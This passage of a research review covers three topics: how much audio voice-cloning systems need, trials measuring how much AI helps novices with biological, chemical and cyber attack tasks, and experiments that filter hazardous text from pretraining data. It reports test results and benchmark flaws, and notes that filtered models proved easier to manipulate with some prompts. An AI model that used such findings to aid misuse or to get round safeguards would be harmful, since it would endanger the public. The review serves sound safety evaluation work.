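The system learns to do this from pairs of recordings by the same speaker. Ma and colleagues trained it to produce the second recording from the first recording and the text of the second. Because the two recordings contain different words, the system has to pick up what stays the same when a person says something else, rather than repeat the first recording. It can then do this for speakers who were not in the training data.

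To score the result, researchers use a speaker-verification model $g$, which turns a recording into a vector as a face extractor does with a photo. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for two recordings:

$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\frac{\langle g(x),g(y)\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

Voice-similarity scores have a maximum of 1, but even genuine recordings of one person score well below that. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), pairs of real recordings scored about 0.66 when the speaker was the same and 0.09 when the speakers were different. A clone can score higher than a genuine recording, probably because it also copies the mood and sound quality of the clip it was made from. Listeners in that study rated clones 4.44 out of 5 for similarity to the clip, and other real recordings of the same people only 3.89. A very high score therefore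 doesn't prove that an impersonation is more convincing. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers use different verification models and test recordings.

### How long the clip has to be

Most experiments find that longer clips help, with diminishing returns. Ma and colleagues tested clips of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds from 30 speakers, and average similarity rose from 0.378 to 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569. The true difference is probably larger, because their system also uses a separate summary of the voice, always taken from the full 24 seconds. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), which describes a company's Turkish speech system, reports similarity of 0.56 with 5 seconds and between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. About two minutes of fine-tuning on the target's voice raised similarity well above that.

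Other systems need less audio. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that similarity levelled off at 4 seconds of audio and dropped sharply below 2. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), human listeners rated similarity at 3.87 for 2-second clips, 3.94 for 4 seconds, 4.02 for 6 and 4.03 for 8. These differences barely exceed the margins of error.

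*When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found no consistent effect of clip length, and some voices came out worse with longer clips. But the researchers had made many of the longer clips by joining short ones, which left unnatural breaks in the speech. They concluded that a clean, continuous recording matters more than a long one.

These differences matter little to someone worried about impersonation. A voicemail greeting usually lasts longer than 4 seconds, and one short video can provide 30 seconds of audio. Removing most of one's recordings from the web won't help much if a single clear one remains.

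### How much training speech a system needs

Experiments on the amount of training speech are rarer because each data point requires training another model. *MegaTTS 3* (2025) reports one of the more useful series, in which the same model was trained on four amounts of English and Chinese speech and tested on 400 samples from various sources. The error rate is the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong when it transcribed the output.

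| Hours of training speech | Speaker similarity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 4.27% |
| 40,000 | 0.63 | 2.98% |
| 200,000 | 0.65 | 2.34% |
| 600,000 | 0.66 | 2.10% |

The first 20-fold increase in speech raised similarity by 0.11, but the next 15-fold increase raised it by only 0.03. Enlarging the model helped more at that point. With 600,000 hours of speech, a model 14 times as large reached a similarity of 0.74.

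With even less training speech, models copy voices poorly. In *WavTTS* (2026), models trained on 585 hours scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on unfamiliar speakers, while the same models trained on about 100,000 hours scored between 0.56 and 0.65. Real recordings scored 0.73. The difference between the models may not be due to quantity alone, because the small collection consisted of audiobooks and the large one of more varied online speech.

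Careful data preparation may partly make up for having less data. *PilotTTS* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.815 in English, higher than the rival systems it lists, after training on about 200,000 hours of speech. It attributes this to thorough data cleaning and the way the model processes the clip. Without a version trained on uncleaned speech, it is hard to tell how much the cleaning contributed.

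A developer can also get training speech from another model. Saygili and colleagues trained Alania-2 on 18,195 hours of speech, of which 90% was generated by a larger open model, much of it in invented voices. One high-end chip produced 83 seconds of audio per second, so generating the 16,423 synthetic hours they kept would take a single chip about 200 hours. The larger model was itself trained on real speech, but once such a model can be downloaded, later developers need much less real speech of their own.

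### Removing one person or a whole corpus

Kim and colleagues tested whether removing people's recordings from the training data makes their voices harder to clone, an experiment that was missing for faces. They trained a cloning model on 50,000 hours of English speech, then trained another from scratch without ten of the speakers, who each had about 20 minutes of speech in the data. Deleting the recordings barely protected them, as the clones' average similarity to their real voices fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. Both models imitated the same ten people, so differences between groups of speakers can't explain the result.

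*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) found no advantage for speakers in the training data of a different model. The model scored 0.657 for ten of those speakers and 0.668 for ten people it had never trained on, though the two groups' recordings came from different collections.

As with faces, protecting a particular person means making the system treat that person differently. Kim and colleagues trained their model to respond to clips of the ten speakers with a random voice. Similarity for those speakers fell to 0.169, while for other people it fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Lee, Shin and Lee left the model unchanged and suppressed the features of a blocked voice while the system generated speech. This reduced similarity to 0.477 for people in the training data and 0.488 for people outside it. Both methods require a recording of the person who wants protection,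 so that person has to give the developer more data rather than less. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave out the second method.

For faces, the equivalent of deleting those recordings makes a difference of at most a few percentage points, so protection still depends mainly on the search database. For pseudonymous text, the things useful to delete are the posts themselves and the pages that connect the same details to a real name.

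Withholding a whole corpus could achieve more, because each of these systems needs a large body of examples. Dulhanty and Wong did not vary the size of the training set, so their study can't show how much worse ArcFace would be without MS-Celeb-1M. It would presumably be much worse unless another collection of similar size and variety replaced it. The text pipeline depends on general-purpose language models, which could still summarise and compare profiles if one forum were excluded from their training. A developer who removed enough text to prevent this would have a model that was bad at reading in general.

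Suppose developers lost every podcast and online video but kept the roughly 60,000 hours of public-domain audiobooks used to train VALL-E. As a rough estimate from the figures in *MegaTTS 3*, voice similarity would be between 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.66 for ten times as much speech. This may overstate how useful audiobooks are, since they contain little natural conversation. Still, reducing similarity to about 0.5 would require leaving developers with only around 2,000 hours of speech and preventing them from generating more with the cloning models that people have already downloaded.

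## Trials of what people can do with a search engine and with AI

A face search gives its user a name, but a language model that explains hazardous science gives only text, much of which was already on the web in some form. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 for this risk, The Decoder reported that the company considered information about biological hazards "relatively easy" to find without AI. A model trained on public papers might therefore add almost nothing for someone who already has a search engine, or it might add a great deal by picking out the right papers, explaining them and helping when something goes wrong. Some researchers have changed their views on this, including Kyle O'Brien, who works on pretraining data filtering.

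### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the web, and the other can use the web and an AI system. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more capable or motivated than people who don't. Experts then score the work, ideally without knowing who had AI. Anthropic, which has run several such trials, compares its models with the web because that is the alternative people can access most easily.

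Researchers report the result in three ways that are easy to confuse. If $p_A$ is the success rate with AI and $p_W$ the rate with the web alone, then:

$$\text{Difference}=p_A-p_W\qquad\text{Risk ratio}=\frac{p_A}{p_W}\qquad\text{Odds ratio}=\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_W/(1-p_W)}$$

A rise from 5% to 17% is a difference of 12 percentage points, a risk ratio of 3.4 and an odds ratio of 3.9. A 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, the AI may have made no difference.

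The choice of task matters at least as much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot with OpenAI's o1 model, separates knowledge-based uplift, which is help with describing a procedure, from "real uplift", which is help with carrying it out. Most trials measure knowledge-based uplift.

### The trials of 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report from the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 small teams to plan a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the web, and others also had one of two language models from 2023. Teams with one model scored slightly below the web-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. Differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64).

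The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

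These results are weak evidence of safety, since trials this small could easily miss a moderate effect and the models tested are long out of date. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that researchers should treat both trials as a guide to designing better ones.

### Answering questions and writing plans

Novices have gained most on difficult written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times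 more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten of the participants did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, so those results depend heavily on how ten people used it.

AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, where the web-only group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given participants the key paper for these tasks, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks was in finding the right source. The evidence is thin, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set of tasks and the models refused some requests.

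Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, experts with only the web scored 33%, and novices with AI scored 25%. The novices evidently did not get the full benefit of the models.

A much larger trial found less uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, compared a search engine with an unnamed model that had not yet been released. They recruited 527 non-experts to each write a plan for a hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Each type of attack had three groups of 35 to 49 people. One group planned with the model, one without it, and one without it before using it to revise their plans.

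Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard, and biology showed the least improvement. The standard is strict enough to miss smaller effects that would still help an attacker.

Expert-level instructions did not reliably lead to better plans. Reviewers rated the model's instructions expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans improved materially. A developer who tested only the quality of the model's answers would have judged the two domains equally worrying.

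*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks with or without AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with a technical background. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. Novices benefited most at the start, an effect the researchers call "onboarding" uplift. AI seems to have given them enough basic skill, or enough motivation, to keep going.

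### Developers' own trials

Developers can test a model before release and with its safeguards removed, but they have usually done so with few people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was by then more than a year old. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in Anthropic's trials was notable and contributed to the company's stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4.

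In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhDs but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol, which graders checked for 18 errors that would each make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of a web-only group, though that group had only six people. Every participant's protocol had at least one fatal error. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 errors over five attempts, so the biologists seem to have added little.

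Results from groups this small are unstable. People using the older Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 errors, one fewer than people using its successor. The Opus 4.5 users had four days to do the work instead of three, which may explain the difference, but it could also be due to chance.

For later models, Anthropic has relied more on expert judgement. In June 2026, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1 in September, it had teams of biologists and AI specialists design a defence against a crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' work from the generalists'. All the teams had the model, so this exercise tested how much biological expertise still matters when AI is available. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but there was no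 web-only group to test that.

### Trials in a laboratory

Written tasks do not test the hands-on part of biology, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that need some of the same skills as more dangerous work. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. Seventy-six participants had only the web, and the other 77 had both the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

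Five people in the web-only group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three of the trial's core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. On the task where it helped most, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the web-only group (p = 0.059). After seeing the data, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

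Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results still make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

The novices' failures had more than one cause. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. That fits the common view that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that the models had also often given wrong advice.

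Rodriguez and colleagues examined one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Of these, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21%, which makes laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method, which raises the rate to 41%. Some of the others might have failed in the laboratory anyway, but many went wrong at a step that required no manual skill. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that contributed to these failures.

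The UK's AI Security Institute found a larger effect on written protocols. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol with AI as with the web alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Such successes are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because more than half of the web-only group in Hong and colleagues' trial managed a task that experts had expected to be difficult.

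Researchers struggle to run laboratory trials fast enough to keep up with new models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a co-author's lessons from the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models appeared during it. Participants may also have underused the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work to ask what had gone wrong. But the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

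Even a precise result would not directly measure the danger. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

### Access to information and the ability to use it

Most people in the web-only groups failed, even with search engines, textbooks and public databases. In the laboratory trial, 71 of 76 did not complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Zhang and colleagues' web-only novices got about one answer in twenty right. For most beginners, then, access to public text is not enough. Some had more practical ability than expected, however. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest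 routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

Where AI groups did better, the models probably supplied part of what the novices lacked. They found relevant sources and explained them, and Zhang and colleagues' participants most often rated explanation as the most useful help. AI also increased the share of answers in which someone had corrected a major error by 37 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 67). Selecting sources, explaining them and troubleshooting all draw on general skills as well as on hazard knowledge. Users need some knowledge too, since in the tests of Mythos 5.1, those who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

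This makes it hard to predict what removing hazardous text from a model's training data would do. The uplift from an ordinary model has two parts:

$$S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{web}}=(S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{filtered}})+(S_{\text{filtered}}-S_{\text{web}})$$

Here $S_{\text{web}}$ is the success rate with the web alone, $S_{\text{full}}$ the rate with the web and an ordinary model, and $S_{\text{filtered}}$ the rate with the web and a model trained on filtered data. The first bracket is the uplift that filtering would prevent. The second is the uplift that a filtered model would still provide by finding and explaining public material.

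None of these trials compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so they measure only the total uplift from AI, not how much of it filtering would prevent. On the written biology tasks, for example, scores rose from 5% to 17%. If novices with a filtered model scored 7%, filtering would prevent 10 of the 12 points of uplift. If they scored 14%, it would prevent only 3 points and would hardly hinder an attacker with a search engine.

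## Experiments that remove hazardous text before training

To measure how much filtering reduces what a model learns, researchers must train at least two models from scratch that differ only in their training data. Several teams have now done this, testing the models with exam questions instead of using human participants.

### How a filter works

A filter has to find a small amount of unwanted text among hundreds of millions of documents, using far less compute than training the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a filter meant to produce a language model without the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Its questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

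The researchers built the filter using papers supplied with WMDP, 24,453 labelled hazardous and 66,360 on general biology. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the hazardous papers, then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They discarded terms that were also common in the general papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms.

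Searching for keywords takes little compute. On a set of labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The others might be vaccine leaflets or pages about a pet's infection.

A classifier can then review what the list has flagged. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 198,184 labelled documents to give each text a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that resembles the hazardous papers. Most web pages look nothing like scientific papers, so the training examples also included papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and a sample of real web pages. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and one high-scoring chunk is enough to remove the whole document. If $k(d)$ is the number of listed terms in document $d$, $s(c)$ the score of chunk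 $c$ and $\tau$ the threshold, the rule is:

$$\text{remove } d \iff k(d)\ge 2\ \text{ and }\ \max_{c\in d}s(c)>\tau$$

The choice of $\tau$ depends on how much harmless text the developer is willing to lose. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to miss as little hazardous text as possible, so they set it at 0.0105. They also tried 0.5, which removed 0.94% of the main training documents. The keyword list alone flagged 8.42% of them, or about 35 million. If the higher threshold separates hazardous from harmless text roughly correctly, about eight in nine of the web documents that the list flags are harmless.

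Removing documents leaves less text to train on, which could make a model worse at everything and spoil the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reused a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). When they used the classifier, they also replaced some of the removed text with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the proportion of science similar. They also tried adding falsified versions of the hazardous papers, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false papers often raised scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

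Creating and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About two-thirds of that went to using Llama to produce labels and examples, which a developer would have to do only once. Filtering should therefore add a smaller percentage to the computation needed for a larger model.

### A test that rewards good guessing

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three large language models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20.

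The researchers made two corrected versions of the test. The first drops the 405 guessable questions and keeps the remaining 868. The second, called a cloze test, hides the options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust it for the answer's length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version omits 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

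Neither correction is perfect. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that a model can sometimes legitimately answer from the options alone. A model that knows virology might recognise the only true statement among four, so some of the 405 discarded questions may have been testing knowledge. Cleaning can also leave shortcuts in place. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to answer without seeing the question scored 87% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and 93% on a version meant to have fewer shortcuts.

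WMDP's cybersecurity questions may have similar problems. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of them after the researchers tried to restore knowledge they had suppressed in a model. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy recovered, compared with one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the recovered accuracy may come from better guessing.

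### Results for models with 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more selective material that included scientific papers and exam-style questions. All the project's pretraining runs together cost $476,000 under one computing contract.

Their strong filter used only the keyword list. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the final one. The weak filter was identical in the main stage, but in the final stage the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and the filter removed only 4.96% of documents. The filters therefore differ less than their names suggest, since both models had the same keyword-only filter for 500 of their 550 billion tokens.

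| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio with the options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

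With the options hidden, both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter only halved the margin above chance, from 18 points for the unfiltered model to 9. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, which led the project, describes the best filters as reducing WMDP-Bio scores to near chance, but this is true only of the version with hidden options. The remaining 9 points could come from knowledge that the filter missed or from guessing strategies that still worked after the cleaning.

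The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving them less familiar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them stayed the same, and unfamiliarity with the format probably doesn't explain that gap.

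The filters did little damage to the models' other abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA is probably not a real benefit, because the extra exam practice shifted LAMBADA scores by a similar amount. MMLU is a poor measure of how much harmless biology the models lost, since only four of its 57 subjects are closely related to what the filters removed.

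EleutherAI had expected more damage from discarding almost a tenth of the training documents. It concluded that failing to remove hazardous text is usually a bigger worry than removing too much harmless text. That may depend on how much text a developer has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which is about filtering for quality rather than safety, finds that training on unfiltered data can work best when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful. Losing a tenth of the data would then do more damage than it did for O'Brien and colleagues, who trained their models on only slightly more than one pass through the text.

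The filter's keyword list probably inflated these results. The researchers built it from WMDP's own hazardous papers, including papers that WMDP's makers used to write the questions, so the filter targeted the material on the test. A developer worried about real weapons has no equivalent list of the papers an attacker would need, and may not want to assemble one.

### Anthropic's six classifiers

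In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of experimental models at Anthropic. They compared six ways of finding that information.

| Method | Basis for the score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
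| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what is harmful | Very high |
| Loss comparison, fine-tuned | Whether a model trained on harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | Very high |
| Loss comparison, prompted | The same, but using a model shown harmful examples in its prompt | Very high |
| fastText | Individual words and pairs of adjacent words | Low |
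| Name matching | The density of listed names in the document | Lowest |

To test the classifiers, the researchers needed documents that they already knew to be harmful or harmless. They had none, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version without safety training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if precision $P$ and recall $R$ are both high:

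$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. But the prompted classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have been too expensive to run over the whole training corpus. The researchers scanned everything with the fine-tuned classifier instead and tried adding the prompted one as a second step.

With this addition, the filter no longer helped. Models trained on data from the two-step filter scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The fine-tuned classifier worked better alone, and adding name matching did not consistently improve it.

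Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Versions of the model that the prompted classifier used had written the synthetic set, which consisted of answers to exam questions. Real hazardous information might be in a table halfway through a long paper, or in a forum post that never mentions weapons. They also suspect that harm is difficult to define in a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples. A second step that reviews flagged documents can presumably only clear them, so if its rules were too narrow, it would have put back much of what the first step found. That would explain why the filter had no effect, and the slight increase in harmful knowledge may just be noise. The experiment doesn't show how the prompted classifier would have performed if the team had been able to run it on every document.

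With the fine-tuned classifier alone, at the threshold the researchers chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This looks like a small change, but guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance to begin with. The filtered model was 5.8 points above it:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

The filter therefore removed a third of the margin over chance. Anthropic gives an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each accuracy figure, so if the two errors are independent, the reduction could easily be as low as about 28% or as high as about 39%. If a model is always right except when it guesses at random, the unfiltered model answered about 12% of the questions without guessing and the filtered one about 8%.

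These are small amounts of knowledge. The 25% baseline also looks doubtful, because always choosing the longest option would beat both models by more than 12 points on the biology questions. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not remove guessable questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2.9-point drop came from lost knowledge.

The filter caused no significant drop in performance on general exam questions, prose, computer code, or harmless chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were noisy, with some thresholds raising the score and others lowering it. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, which overlap most with the material the filter was meant to remove.

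### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or remove each one entirely, even though a harmless article may contain one hazardous paragraph and a hazardous paper contains many ordinary sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to learn much about weapons, so they aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of other subjects, of which biology was the closest to medicine.

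They first had to label individual words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. About 600 of the features concerned medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one less strongly. The second step helps to label whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is obviously medical.

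The labelling tool was too slow for a whole training corpus, so the researchers used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. It uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can mean an infection or malicious software. The classifier found some medical text in about 77% of documents. A separate classifier that labelled whole documents flagged 18% of them as medical, and about half the tokens in those documents were not medical.

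Rathi and Radford tested two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model processes the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model does not see it. With either method, the rest of the document stays in the training data.

They report the effect as a compute slowdown. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss, and the loss falls as they use more computation for training. Suppose that a filtered model trained with computation $C_f$ has a loss of $L_f(C_f)$ on medical text. The researchers estimate how much computation, $C_b$, an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

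$$L_b(C_b)=L_f(C_f),\qquad \text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, meaning that an unfiltered model could match the filtered model's performance on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing medical documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times. These figures don't measure the computation needed to restore the knowledge, because fine-tuning a finished model is a different task that takes much less.

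Such large ratios can correspond to fairly modest differences in loss. For an unfiltered model, loss falls roughly as a power of computation, $L_b\propto C^{-\alpha}$, so:

$$\text{slowdown}=\left(\frac{L_f(C_f)}{L_b(C_f)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.05, for instance, a 19% higher loss would mean a slowdown of about 30-fold, and a 56% higher loss about 7,000-fold. The larger figure is less certain. The computation used to train Rathi and Radford's models varied by a factor of about 100, so 1/7,000 of the largest model's budget appears to be less than they used for the smallest unfiltered model. They would have had to extend the curve beyond their data to estimate the larger slowdown.

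The effect was also large on other tests. After further training to answer questions, both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Scores on exams in harmless subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology for models trained with token filtering. The filtered models also gave much worse answers to open-ended health questions. One model blamed botulism, a form of food poisoning, on bullying, peer pressure and social media. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the drop in correctness, tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

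Token filtering also seemed more selective than document filtering. In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed between 3% and 50%. When both methods worsened medical prediction equally, removing tokens worsened biology prediction less than removing documents did.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a smaller advantage for token filtering when they compared the methods on exam answers. They measured how much each method raised the loss on correct answers, relative to an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 for medicine and 0.44 for biology, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Both methods therefore affected medicine, the target, about three times as much as biology, which they were meant to spare. Glarou and Jaggi used only one setting of each filter at that size,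 so a better threshold might have made token filtering more selective.

Both approaches depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately introduced errors, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this makes the model worse at everything else too. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was also about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

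### Whether a model must know a subject to refuse it

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and filtering could make that harder. According to Rathi and Radford's summary of earlier research on toxic language, training on less toxic text makes models less toxic but also makes it harder to teach them how to respond to toxic requests. The usual explanation is that a model must be able to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

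O'Brien and colleagues found some support for this in tests of two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another team had trained, one on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was considerably easier to manipulate with one type of prompt. They suspect the explanation applies to tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, but not to precise knowledge. A model can learn rudeness from almost any large body of text, but technical facts come from relatively few documents.

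Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

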